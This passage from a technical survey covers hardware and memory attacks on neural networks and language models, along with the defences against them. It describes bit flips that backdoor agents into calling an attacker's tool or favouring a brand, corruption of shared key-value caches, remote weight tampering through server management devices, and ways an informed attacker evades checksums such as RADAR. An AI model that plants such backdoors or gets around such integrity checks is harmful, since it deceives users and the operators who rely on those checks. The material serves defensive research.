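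Lin and colleagues also tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, which has 80 billion weights. They switched the experts off by hand instead of flipping bits. Across ten tasks, the agent wrote about six times as much planning text as usual, much of it repeated characters. They also switched experts off by hand in a test that made two models spend longer on their written reasoning before answering.

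The group produced none of the flips in hardware. The attack on Mixtral needed three flips for each of 37 experts, or 111 specific bits, which would be very hard to match with weak memory cells. An operator could also notice the jump in average answer length. A length limit caps the computation used by each request but does not repair the model.

### Agents that choose the attacker's tool

An agent is a language model that works in several steps and calls outside tools, such as a shop's search function. *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, March 2026) showed that flipping bits in the model's weights can change which tool the agent calls. For example, an agent might search Alibaba instead of Walmart and still recommend the same product. The user would see nothing wrong, but the attacker could divert traffic to one company or collect the user's queries.

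The attacker knows the weights and how the agent works, and can flip up to 50 bits. The attack activates when a chosen word appears in the model's input. The group also tested a version that steers a shopping agent towards one brand. They used six 8-bit models with 3 to 13 billion weights for the shopping tests and six with up to 8 billion for the tool-choice tests.

| Aim | Where the trigger appears | Attack success rate | Answers that stayed the same |
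|---|---|---|---|
| Call the attacker's tool | input to the step that chooses a tool | 67% to 100% | 90% to 98% |
| Recommend the attacker's brand | the user's request | 93% to 99% | 90% to 100% |
| Recommend the attacker's brand | a list returned by a tool | 22% to 94% | 75% to 95% |

In the last column, the shopping figures cover only requests without the trigger, while the tool-choice figures cover the agent's final answers with or without it. The attack worked less well when the trigger was in a tool's output, because that text is much longer than a user's request and the trigger has less influence on the result. The figures may rest on few examples. All twelve individual results behind the shopping figures in the last column are multiples of 5%, as they would be with a test set of 20 requests.

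A rule that limits the agent to approved tools would not stop the attack if both tools are on the list. Comparing the agent's tool calls with those of a clean copy would reveal the difference, but checking only the final answer would not. Wang and colleagues also tried making the 100 bits most useful to the attack impossible to flip. The attack found others and still succeeded more than 90% of the time at steering recommendations from the user's request. They do not report flipping any bits in real memory.

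### What the key-value cache stores

Besides its weights, a running language model also depends on a key-value cache. The model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the program saves two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each earlier token in every layer. These lists make up the cache.

The model uses the keys to calculate a share for each earlier token, then uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values. Suppose two earlier tokens have values of 2 and 4 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The result is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. If someone flips the sign bit of the first value, the same calculation gives −1.8 + 0.4 = −1.4. The model's weights are unchanged, but the flipped bit may affect every later token that draws on that value.

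Many requests to a service begin with the same text, usually the operator's standing instructions to the model. The serving program vLLM computes the cache for this text once and reuses it for all of these requests, a method called prefix sharing. It divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and identifies each block by a hash of its text and all the text before it. GPU memory holds one copy of each shared block. vLLM never rewrites a full block, but it also doesn't check whether the stored keys and values have changed. The hash can't be used to detect a change, because vLLM computes it from the text and not from the keys and values.

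### One flip in a shared block

*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, April 2026) measures the effect of flipping one bit in a shared block. The researchers simulated every fault by using their own software to change one bit of a randomly chosen value, and they did not show that an attacker could reach that bit through Rowhammer. They assumed that the attacker is a co-tenant on the same GPU who does not need to know or change the model's weights.

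The main test used Qwen3-8B in bfloat16 and a shared prompt of about 103 tokens. For each of the 16 bit positions, the researchers ran 150 trials with 2 to 32 requests at a time and compared the answers before and after flipping that bit. The answers were identical in all 60 control trials, which had no flip.

| Bit flipped | Average share of answers changed | Trials with no change | Trials that produced nonsense |
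|---|---|---|---|
| lowest fraction bit | 19.8% | 54 of 150 | 0 |
| highest fraction bit | 42.7% | 18 of 150 | 0 |
| sign bit | 45.9% | 16 of 150 | 0 |
| top exponent bit | 91.9% | 0 of 150 | 127 |

Even the smallest change can alter the answer when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. The bit flip reverses their order, so the model picks the other token and continues the answer from there. In one example, "Hydrogen" or "Helium" became "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". Flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions almost always left the text coherent.

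The flip affected only requests that used the damaged block. In 120 trials, the researchers sent a second group of requests with a different shared prompt, and none of those answers changed.

The damage did not fade with use. The researchers sent 100 requests in a row through a damaged block, and did this 240 times across two models. A sign flip changed about half of the answers throughout, and vLLM never discarded the block. When vLLM needs space, it removes the least recently used blocks, so a popular prompt's blocks can stay in memory for a long time.

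The fault is hard to notice because most altered answers read normally, users with other prompts see no change, and the operator seldom has a clean answer to compare them with. Neither a checksum of the weights nor CFI would detect the change.

A flipped weight, by contrast, is used in every request until the operator reloads the model. Yamamoto and Matsuura argue that comparing requests would therefore easily reveal weight tampering. This is true of a flip that ruins the model, but TFL and the one-flip image backdoors also leave most answers unchanged. Weight and cache attacks differ more clearly in what the attacker controls and needs to know. TFL lets the attacker choose the false answer but requires knowing the exact weights, while a random cache flip changes answers unpredictably and requires no knowledge of the weights.

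### How often a changed answer is wrong

A changed answer may still be correct. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (November 2026), Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how often a flip turns a correct answer into a wrong one. They again simulated the faults in Qwen3-8B, this time at 30 random places in the shared prompt's cache. The table shows the results for the highest fraction bit. The results for the sign bit were similar.

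| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |

The April results therefore make the attack look more harmful than it usually is. Some of the changes are also no larger than normal variation. Grouping the requests differently, without any flip, changed 11% of the programming answers. It made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flip. But even small rates produce many errors on a busy service. At the trivia rate, the model would give about 310 extra wrong answers for every 100,000 questions it would normally answer correctly.

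Nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the model already answered inconsistently. On trivia, these questions made up 11% of the total and accounted for every harmful change. The resulting errors look much like the model's ordinary mistakes. On the multiple-choice test, 46% of the harmed answers also lacked the required closing tag, and an automatic check could catch that omission. On the other tasks, every harmed answer had the tag.

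The researchers also tested a shared prompt that told the model to decline medical questions. Eleven of the 30 flips made the model add a medical claim after declining, but this happened on only two of the 89 requests. In one case it linked a stiff neck to the user's pillow or sleeping position.

### A checksum for cached blocks

An operator can compare weights with a good copy on disk, but cached blocks have no such copy. Recomputing a block may not reproduce it exactly, because small differences in GPU rounding can change some of its bits. The operator therefore has to record a checksum of each block soon after the program creates it.

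Yamamoto and Matsuura added such a check to vLLM in about 100 lines of code. When a block is full, the program computes a hash of its keys and values and stores the hash in the computer's main memory. Before each reuse, it hashes the block again. If the two hashes differ, it discards the block and recomputes it from the prompt.

The check caught all 120 simulated flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests. It caused no measurable slowdown: the model produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it. However, the researchers sent one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, the program would have to copy each block, about 2.25 mebibytes for this model, from the GPU to the processor. A shared prompt of 2,000 tokens fills 125 blocks, so each request would require copying about 280 mebibytes. Hashing the blocks on the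 GPU could avoid this copying.

The check also has two short gaps. An attacker could flip a bit after the check but before the GPU reads the block, which can affect one batch of requests before the next check would catch it. An attacker could also flip a bit before the program has recorded the first hash. That change could last longer, because the program would record the damaged block as correct.

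The researchers sent vLLM's maintainers a patch on 8 April 2026, but the maintainers declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments. Nobody has yet used Rowhammer to flip a bit in a long-lived shared block, although the researchers cite a 2025 attack, CacheTrap, that targeted the temporary cache of a single request. On machines with error correction switched off, the check would also catch accidental memory errors that alter a cached block.

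## Checksums and hardened weights

Unlike the cache check by Yamamoto and Matsuura, a check on weights can use reference values that the owner computes from the original model file before deployment.

Some defences restore damaged weights as well as detecting changes. Others make bit flips less likely or less harmful without detecting them.

### RADAR's two-bit signatures

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) designed the checksum in *RADAR* to detect the flips that the Bit-Flip Attack usually chooses. They ran the attack 100 times on each of two 8-bit image classifiers, with ten simulated flips each time. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18 hit the top bit of a weight. Most of the chosen weights were close to zero, so flipping the top bit turned a small number into a large one.

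RADAR works as follows:

1. The defender divides each layer's weights into groups, taking weights that are far apart in memory. In a layer of 128 weights, the first group might hold weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. The spacing can be secret.
2. The defender adds up the weights in each group. A secret 16-bit key, different for each layer, determines which weights have their signs reversed first.
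3. Two bits of the sum become the group's signature. The defender stores it in memory on the processor chip, where Rowhammer cannot reach it.
4. When the running program fetches weights from main memory, it computes each group's signature again and compares it with the stored one.
5. If the two differ, the program sets every weight in the group to zero.

The program checks the weights after they arrive on the chip, just before using them. This leaves no gap between check and use like the one that let an attacker swap a web address in GHTTPD after it was checked.

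If M is the sum, the two signature bits are

A = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2 and B = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

where the brackets mean rounding down. Flipping a top bit changes the sum by 128, so B changes after any odd number of such flips. A catches two flips in the same direction, which change the sum by 256. The table shows a group with the weights 5, 20, −10 and 30, leaving out the secret key for now.

| Top or lowest bits flipped | Weights afterwards | Sum | A, B |
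|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5, 20, −10, 30 | 45 | 0, 0 |
| top bit of the first | −123, 20, −10, 30 | −83 | 1, 1 |
| top bits of the first two | −123, −108, −10, 30 | −211 | 1, 0 |
| top bits of the first and third | −123, 20, 118, 30 | 45 | 0, 0 |
| lowest bit of the first | 4, 20, −10, 30 | 44 | 0, 0 |

Setting a whole group of a few hundred weights to zero usually does less harm than keeping one weight that has become very large, because most weights are close to zero anyway. It also takes almost no time, whereas the alternatives Li and colleagues mention are to stop and download a clean copy or to switch to a backup system.

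On ResNet-18, RADAR detected about 96% of bit flips. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.79% to 5.66% after five flips and to 0.18% after ten. The table shows its accuracy after RADAR zeroed the failing groups.

| Weights per group | After five flips | After ten flips |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67.51% | 66.33% |
| 256 | 66.15% | 64.96% |
| 512 | 62.87% | 60.69% |

In the abstract, the recovered accuracy after ten flips is above 69%, but none of the paper's detailed results are that high. Smaller groups lose fewer healthy weights but need more signatures. With 512 weights per group, the signatures for the whole network take 5.6 kilobytes.

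In a simulation of an eight-core Arm processor, this version slowed ResNet-18 by 0.58%, or 1.83% when the groups mixed distant weights. A 13-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a standard code for catching accidental errors, slowed the network by 9.7% and needed 36.4 kilobytes.

### What two bits miss

The last two rows of the table of sums show the kinds of changes the signature can miss. Flips in opposite directions cancel, and small changes seldom move the sum past a multiple of 128. If the sum is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples, a flip that shifts it by 64 changes the signature half the time, and a flip that shifts it by 1 does so less than 1% of the time.

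The secret key makes it harder for an attacker to choose flips that cancel out. If the key reverses the sign of −10, the original sum is 65 and the two opposite flips change it to −191, which changes A. An attacker without the key cannot tell which pairs of flips will cancel, or which weights share a group. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the checksum but not its secrets and added ten flips to ResNet-20 to cancel the first ten. Detection stayed at about its usual level when the groups mixed distant weights, but dropped sharply when they didn't.

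An attacker can also avoid flipping the top bit. On ResNet-20, this attack took about 30 flips instead of ten, and a third signature bit would detect them.

An attacker who learns RADAR's secrets can evade it with very little extra effort. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) simulated such an attacker against three language models that a single bit flip could ruin. Adding a second flip in the same group kept the signature unchanged. The two flips raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 5.18 to about 21,800, as high as without RADAR.

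RADAR, a defense that zeroes any group of weights that fails its checksum, can do more harm than the faults themselves. In one test, about three in every 10,000 weight bits were flipped at random, an average of 1.2 flips per group of 512 weights. Without RADAR, four language models failed (perplexity above 100) in between 0.1% and 3.4% of trials. With RADAR, all four failed every time because it zeroed so many groups. Few attackers could cause that many flips, but an operator should probably reload the model once more than a handful of groups fail.

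A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 removes both blind spots. SHA-256 turns any amount of data into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash. It therefore covers every bit equally and needs no secret key. CRC lacks this protection because anyone who knows the method can calculate a second change that restores the original checksum.

One hash of a whole model would reveal a change but not its location. If the owner of a 16-gigabyte model hashes it in blocks of one mebibyte, the hashes take up about half a megabyte, and the owner can replace any block whose hash no longer matches with an exact copy instead of zeros. Hashing takes more arithmetic per byte than a simple sum.

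A checksum also has to cover every stored parameter. RADAR checks only the 8-bit weights, so it would miss a flip in the higher-precision biases and scales that CoarseHammer targets.

### The cost of checking every weight

A language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each fills 16 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, can read its memory at up to 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes about 4.8 milliseconds. Doing this every second uses about 0.5% of the GPU's memory bandwidth.

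If the operator checks the weights every T seconds and an attacker changes them at a random moment, the model uses the changed weights for an average of T/2 seconds before the next check.

| Time between checks | Share of memory time | Average time before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 4.8% | 0.05 seconds |
| 1 second | 0.48% | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 0.048% | 5 seconds |
| 1 minute | 0.008% | 30 seconds |

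An attacker who can change the weights just after a check has nearly the full interval before the next one. An attacker with ordinary write access could even restore the original weights before that check. To keep bad answers from reaching users, the operator could hold each answer until a later check passes, which would delay it by up to T seconds.

These figures cover only reading the weights. Hashing adds arithmetic, and sending the weights to the main processor for hashing would be much slower. Over a connection that carries 64 gigabytes a second, each pass would take a quarter of a second.

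Checking the weights at every use, as RADAR does, adds far more overhead on a language model that is writing an answer. The GPU reads nearly all the weights to produce each new token, so reading them again for a checksum roughly doubles the work. Liu and Chen measured this with their own version of RADAR on an H200 GPU. For the largest of four models, RADAR added 131% to the time per generated token but only 4.9% to the time needed to process a prompt. The difference arises because the GPU can process thousands of prompt tokens with one reading of the weights. A periodic check adds much less overhead, and Rowhammer attackers usually need minutes or hours to find and flip the right bits.

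### Who guards the checker

RADAR's signatures and keys are safe from a co-tenant who can only flip bits in main memory, but an attacker who controls the host can read the key, compute matching signatures or switch the check off. Li and colleagues rule this attacker out by assuming that the operating system's kernel is intact.

A digital signature on the reference hashes would stop an attacker from replacing them, but the attacker could still replace the program that compares them. A co-tenant might also disable the comparison by flipping a bit in that program's code, so Chen and colleagues tied BitShield's checksum to a second check.

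The checker also has to read the same copy of the weights that the model uses. An attacker who controls a GPU's page tables, as in GPUBreach, could in principle direct the checker to a clean copy while the model uses an altered one.

Some designs put the checker in a trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, which the processor isolates even from the operating system. Both run on the main processor, though, so a checker inside one may have to fetch GPU weights through a driver that the attacker controls. In *Aegis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that integrity checks are impractical on many ordinary devices because they need a trusted program running all the time.

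### Testing the answer instead of the weights

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that detects changes in language models without a checksum. After each user's request, the program runs a fixed test text through the model and compares the numbers in the model's last layer with a stored result. It releases the model's answer to the user only if the two match exactly.

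The group simulated 500,000 single-bit flips in each of ten models. With a 200-token test, LM-Fix detected 91.1% to 99.8% of them, depending on the model, and added 1% to 7.7% to the time needed for an answer of up to 200 tokens. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate above 94%, but five of the ten models fell short of that. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits and barely changed the models' perplexity.

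LM-Fix also detected all the tested flips from PrisonBreak, an attack that disables a model's refusal to give harmful answers by changing 5 to 25 bits. LM-Fix was not tested against an attacker who knew about it and could target weights that the test text doesn't use. A model looks up each input token in a table of stored numbers, so a 200-token test uses at most 200 rows. If the model uses this table only for input, a flip in any other row would not affect the test. In a mixture-of-experts model, the test would also miss a flip in any expert that the text never activates. A longer or changing test would help, but a hash of the weights covers these parts regardless of the test text.

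The method's main advantage over a hash is that it tests the calculation as well as the stored weights, so it can also catch faults in the GPU's caches and arithmetic. But it did not stop JITterFlip's attacks on PyTorch's code.

LM-Fix can repair weights exactly without a full second copy of them. Suppose the program has stored 10, the total of three weights, 3, 5 and 2. If it later finds that the middle weight is wrong, it can calculate the original value as 10 − 3 − 2 = 5. LM-Fix uses a larger set of such equations to restore up to 50 weights per layer. The stored totals take between 1.9% and 5% of the model's memory. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that a repair is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

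### Decoys for the attacker's search

A defender can check far fewer weights by influencing which ones the attacker targets. The Bit-Flip Attack looks for weights with large gradients, and a weight's gradient is proportional to the signal it receives.

*NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) plants decoys for the attacker. The defender strengthens the signals from a few neurons, which makes the weights that receive those signals look like attractive targets. A checksum then covers only these weights, and the program restores any damaged ones from clean copies. In ResNet-34, the decoys make up about 0.5% of the weights and the copies take 99 kilobytes.

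The group simulated 50 attacks of each kind on six networks. The decoys detected every attack, including those that avoided the largest gradients or the neurons that earlier searches had often chosen. Restoring the decoys brought accuracy to within three percentage points of normal in 85% of DeepHammer attacks and in 75% to 82% of attacks designed to avoid decoys. One attack on VGG-16 put ten of its 13 flips in decoys. Repairing those ten raised accuracy from 10.65% to 90.31%, although the other three remained.

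The defence added between 1.1% and 9.7% to running time. It also lowered the networks' normal accuracy by up to about two points.

An attacker who knows which neurons are decoys can avoid them. Liu and colleagues tested a stronger version, which turns every neuron in the most sensitive layers into a decoy and weakens the signals from other sensitive neurons. An attacker with full knowledge then needed 243 flips to ruin ResNet-20, up from 14.

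Decoys work only if the attacker uses gradients to choose targets. OneFlip and CoarseHammer select targets in other ways, so there is no obvious reason they would hit a decoy. Liu and colleagues also assume that the checker and the clean copies are in a trusted execution environment.

### Weights that limit the damage

Hardening changes the network so that each bit flip does less harm. It helps mainly against Rowhammer, because an attacker with ordinary write access can change as many weights as necessary.

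In 2020, Zhezhi He and colleagues proposed training networks in which many weights can only be −1 or +1. A flip then cannot turn a small weight into a huge one. According to Wang and colleagues, an attacker needs 40 to 300 times as many flips to ruin such a network.

*RA-BNN* (2021) limits the signals between layers, as well as the weights, to −1 or +1. In tests on networks that sort images into ten classes, defeating the smallest took 2,519 bit flips, 125 times as many as for its 8-bit version. Two others still classified 51% and 73% of images correctly after 5,000 flips, the most the test allowed. The researchers considered more than 5,000 flips impossible in practice because an earlier attack had taken 95 hours to flip 91 bits. GPUThor has since caused far more than 5,000 flips on one GPU, though the attacker cannot choose which bits flip.

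Using binary weights requires the defender to train the network from scratch and lowers accuracy. RA-BNN scored 60.9% on ImageNet, nine points higher than an ordinary binary network but well below the roughly 70% of an 8-bit ResNet-18.

Binary networks can also make backdoors easier to plant. Wang and colleagues found that the early backdoor attack TBT needed 50 flips on a binary network to succeed about as often as it did with 206 on an ordinary one. With a limit of 50 flips, TBT did better against He's binary networks in five of eight comparisons and worse in three. Another attack, which makes the network misclassify one chosen image, succeeded at least 98% of the time against all eight. A defence against attacks on accuracy may therefore offer no protection against a backdoor.

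Weight reconstruction, another method from 2020, spreads the effect of a changed weight over several others so that no single error is large. Wang and colleagues describe it as less effective than binary weights.

Liu and Chen applied a similar idea to language models, without retraining them. The harm from a changed weight depends on the signal it multiplies. In one small model, most signals entering a layer were between −0.2 and 0.2, but one reached about 6. Flipping a bit in a weight that receives this signal does about 30 times as much damage as the same flip elsewhere.

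Their defence, Rotated Robustness, mixes the signals so that none is much larger than the rest. For two signals a and b, the mixing step is

(a, b) → ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

This step turns (6, 0) into about (4.24, 4.24). Repeating it across 4,096 signals spreads a lone signal of 6 into about 0.09 in each position. The defender makes the opposite change to the weights in advance, so the layer's result stays the same apart from rounding.

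Liu and Chen let a simulated attacker search eight models for up to 100 harmful bit flips. Without a defence, all eight reached a perplexity above 100 within 18 flips. With Rotated Robustness, six stayed below that perplexity throughout, and the other two exceeded it after 79 and 99 flips. The attacker could read the rotated weights but didn't know the method for choosing the rotation.

In another test, an attacker who knew everything about the defence tried to reproduce a one-flip failure by making the equivalent change to the protected weights. The table shows how many flips this took in Llama-2-7B and the extra running time for a larger model, Mistral-Nemo. Forget and Rewire is a 2024 defence that spreads the work of important connections over less important ones. QuaRot is a similar rotation that other researchers designed to compress models.

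| Defence | Flips to reproduce the failure | Extra time to process a prompt | Extra time per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget and Rewire | 6 | 759% | 221% |
| QuaRot | 12,264 | 15% | 4% |
| Rotated Robustness | 12,197 | 5% | 4% |

Liu and Chen acknowledge that the counts in the thousands are not a minimum for every attack, because a different, smaller set of flips might ruin the protected model. The similar result for QuaRot suggests that most of the protection comes from rotation in general. The time for Forget and Rewire comes from Liu and Chen's own GPU version, and a better version may take less time.

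The larger gap is that the tests let the attacker change only the 8-bit weights, not the scales, the table of input tokens, the numbers that normalise signals between layers, or the data that the defence stores. The excluded values include the kinds that CoarseHammer exploits. Liu and Chen also did not test attacks that plant a backdoor or a false answer.

### Random exits

Aegis is designed to stop backdoors and attacks on one chosen image. It attaches small extra classifiers to a network's hidden layers, creating exits where the network can return an answer early. For each image, the program picks three to five exits at random and uses the first whose confidence is high enough. Changing the last layer will therefore not affect most images. The defender also trains the extra classifiers on signals from a deliberately damaged copy of the network, which makes them less sensitive to bit flips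 in earlier layers.

The table shows how often simulated attacks with 50 flips succeeded against ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the attacker knows how Aegis works and attacks all the exits together.

| Attack | No defence | Aegis | Aegis, attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT backdoor | 70.7% | 19.9% | 31.1% |
| ProFlip backdoor | 96.9% | 19.8% | 38.4% |
| One chosen image | 100% | 6.3% | 60.8% |

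The informed attacks are the more useful measure of Aegis, since a defender cannot count on secrecy. Aegis makes them less reliable but doesn't stop them. Wang and colleagues also produced ten bit flips with Rowhammer, which had a 77.8% success rate on an undefended network and 2.0% with Aegis, but they do not report a hardware test of an attacker who took Aegis into account.

Aegis lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points and leaves the original weights unchanged. Many images exit the network early, so it took 46% to 59% of its usual time on two small devices.

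The protection depends on images leaving evenly from all exits, which may not happen on easy tasks. *An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024), a student project at the University of Toronto, found that handwritten digits mostly left through the early exits, which gives an attacker a smaller target. In all four comparisons, exits trained on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered images resisted ProFlip better than exits trained on a damaged network. The test was small and used one easy dataset, but it casts doubt on whether training on a damaged network is needed.

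Aegis is hard to apply to language models. In a 2026 paper on attacking agents, Wang, who also led the work on Aegis, and colleagues call the changes it makes to the network unsuitable for such systems. They found no existing defence designed for targeted bit flips in agents.

### Moving the weights in memory

The remaining defences are meant to keep the attacker from changing the chosen bit. Memory chips have early refreshes built in, and a defender can also move a row's contents during the attack.

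*DNN-Defender* (2023) proposes swapping rows inside the memory chip to protect a network's weights. It reports that this defense causes no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and keeps a targeted attack from doing more damage than random bit flips.

Northeastern University's *HammerDodger* describes a related method that shuffles a network's channels. If the program also reorders the matching weights in the next layer, the network gives the same answers, but the bit the attacker chose has moved. The defence also monitors the network's output scores for signs of tampering.

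How much protection moving the weights gives depends on the number format, because random flips do little harm to 8-bit weights but can ruin a 32-bit network. A defender who relies on this defense should also separately protect the numbers that an 8-bit network stores at higher precision.

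## Tampering after the model has been verified

Moving weights around in memory hinders an attacker who has to hit one particular cell, but it does little against one who can search memory and write to it directly. Malware on the host can do this, and so can some of the smaller computers inside a server.

The security firm Eclypsium demonstrated such an attack and published a report on it on 29 October 2026. Garland (2026) writes for Eclypsium in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that NVIDIA worked with the company to show how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning while traditional security tools detect nothing. Eclypsium gave the findings exclusively to CNN, where Lyngaas (2026) reported them in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

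### Two changed answers

The target was a computing platform made by NVIDIA. According to Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish news report, the attacker needs access to one of two devices in the server:

- A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system. An attacker who controls it can read and change code and data in the server's memory.
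- A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators manage the server remotely, for example to restart it or update its firmware.

The attack also works only if certain protections are off.

The researchers remotely changed a model's weights, which raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second test, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. That time presumably covers only changing the weights, because the attacker must first break into the device and work out which ones to change. Copying the new weights need not take long, since a fast connection can carry a 16-gigabyte model in a quarter of a second.

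These were changes to a real machine's memory, not simulated faults, and they did not depend on Rowhammer. The size of the effect is harder to judge because neither Kalaycı nor 何 names the model, gives the probability before and after the change, or reports how the altered model did on other questions. A language model's forecast can also shift with the wording of the question, so a fair test would compare many answers from both versions. Two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible.

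It was already clear that a privileged attacker could change a model's answers. Costales and colleagues patched running networks in 2020, and Stojaczyk and Tinoco edited weights in GPU memory in the same month as Eclypsium's report. Both used software on the host, where a security tool might have caught it. A write from a DPU doesn't run a foreign program on the host's processor, so there is no program for code signing to reject or illegal jump for control-flow integrity (CFI) to detect.

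Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the host is still the easiest target. Eclypsium's report also describes subtler aims than a false medical answer. A small change could make a coding model more likely to weaken security certificate checks or choose an unsafe software library. The attacker would then gain a weakness in every program a developer built with the model's help.

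NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this method of attack, 何 reports. The demonstration needed those protections to be off, so the reply doesn't contradict it. Eclypsium and NVIDIA differ in emphasis, and it is unclear how many AI servers run without the protections. Both companies also have a commercial interest in AI security. Eclypsium offers a platform that checks AI infrastructure for tampering, and NVIDIA announced a new security platform for AI agents at about the same time.

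Getting into a management controller may not be very hard. In August 2026, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Its scans found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), runZero's own account, describes flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source firmware for these devices, that let an attacker bypass the login or gain extra privileges. The 86,000 figure is a poor estimate of how many AI systems are at risk, because it covers servers of every kind and an exposed controller may not have one of these flaws.

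### The integrity gap

Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls the underlying problem an "integrity gap" between the trusted files that a machine loaded and the runtime state that produces the answers. A component with enough privileges can change that state after the usual checks have finished.

Suppose a server starts at 9:00 and records the firmware and operating system it loads. At 9:02 it sends its owner a signed report of those records. At 9:03 a program verifies the signature on the model's files, and at 9:04 it copies the weights into GPU memory. If an attacker changes the weights in memory at 9:40, the startup records, the signed report and the signature check are all still accurate, but none of them covers the changed weights that the server uses to produce an answer at 9:41.

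Some protections work throughout the day instead of at one moment.

| Protection | What it establishes | When | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | the files are the ones the signer approved | when a program verifies them, usually before loading | the signer, the verifying program and everything that handles the weights later |
| Measured boot | which firmware and operating system the machine loaded | as each part loads | the first code to run, and each part's later behaviour |
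| IOMMU | a device reaches only the memory assigned to it | at every access that passes through the IOMMU | the operating system that assigns the memory |
| Confidential computing | outside software cannot read or change a protected virtual machine | as long as the virtual machine runs | the processor, the software inside, and anyone who can touch the hardware |
| Attestation | what the hardware has recorded about its own state | when the hardware signs the report, usually at startup | the signing key and the completeness of the records |

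### Signed model files

Until recently, most people who downloaded a model had no standard way to check who had made it. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models. A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the settings and the table that turns text into tokens. The tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The recipient hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed manifest.

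This would catch an attacker who replaced part of a model file on disk, as Qi and colleagues did in one of their tests, but it would miss a backdoor already present when the developer signed the file, or a change made after loading, like Eclypsium's.

The manifest may not be directly usable for checking the weights in memory, because a serving program often rounds the weights to a smaller format, joins several matrices into one or splits them across GPUs as it loads a model. The hash of the bytes in GPU memory then matches nothing in the manifest. An operator can instead load the signed files on a trusted machine, with the same software and settings, and record hashes of the resulting weights as a reference. The signature is still useful for showing that these reference hashes came from the right model.

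*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a newer proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE, which restricts which machines may receive a model's weights and run it. The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips. This restriction makes theft harder, but it does not by itself stop someone from changing the weights on an approved machine.

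### Measured boot

Secure boot refuses to load untrusted software. Measured boot lets everything load but keeps a record that software cannot quietly rewrite. Before each part of the system starts, the part before it computes a digest of it and passes the digest to a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module. The chip holds the record in a register that resets only when the machine restarts. Software cannot write a chosen value there. It can only ask the chip to mix in another digest:

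new value = H(old value, new digest)

where H is a cryptographic hash.

As an illustration, H can be replaced with a much weaker rule that triples the old value and adds the new digest. If the register starts at 0 and the digests are 17 and 25, it holds 17 and then 76. If an attacker alters the second component so that its digest is 26, the register ends at 77. The attacker could then choose a later digest that brings the register back to the expected value, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real hash. Malware that loads late can therefore add to the record but cannot remove the entry that describes it.

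The record proves which software the machine loaded if the first code to run was trustworthy and somebody compares the final value with a known good one. It does not show that the software stayed unchanged after loading or had no flaws. It may also leave out the DPU and the management controller, which start separately with their own firmware. Even a complete record would look normal if the attacker logged in to the DPU with a stolen password, because the firmware would be genuine.

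Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can extend the record beyond startup by measuring files as programs open or run them. Intel recommends it for confidential computing because attestation focuses on measurements taken at boot or launch, which leaves a notable gap afterwards. With suitable rules, it could have recorded the malicious Python library that Stojaczyk and Tinoco used. But it would miss a write to memory made after a program had read the file.

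ADMIN Magazine's *Detecting system compromise* argues that load-time measurements can never cover a program's changing state, because that state doesn't exist yet. The argument holds for a key-value cache or a conversation, but the owner can measure weights again at any time.

### Blocking the device's write

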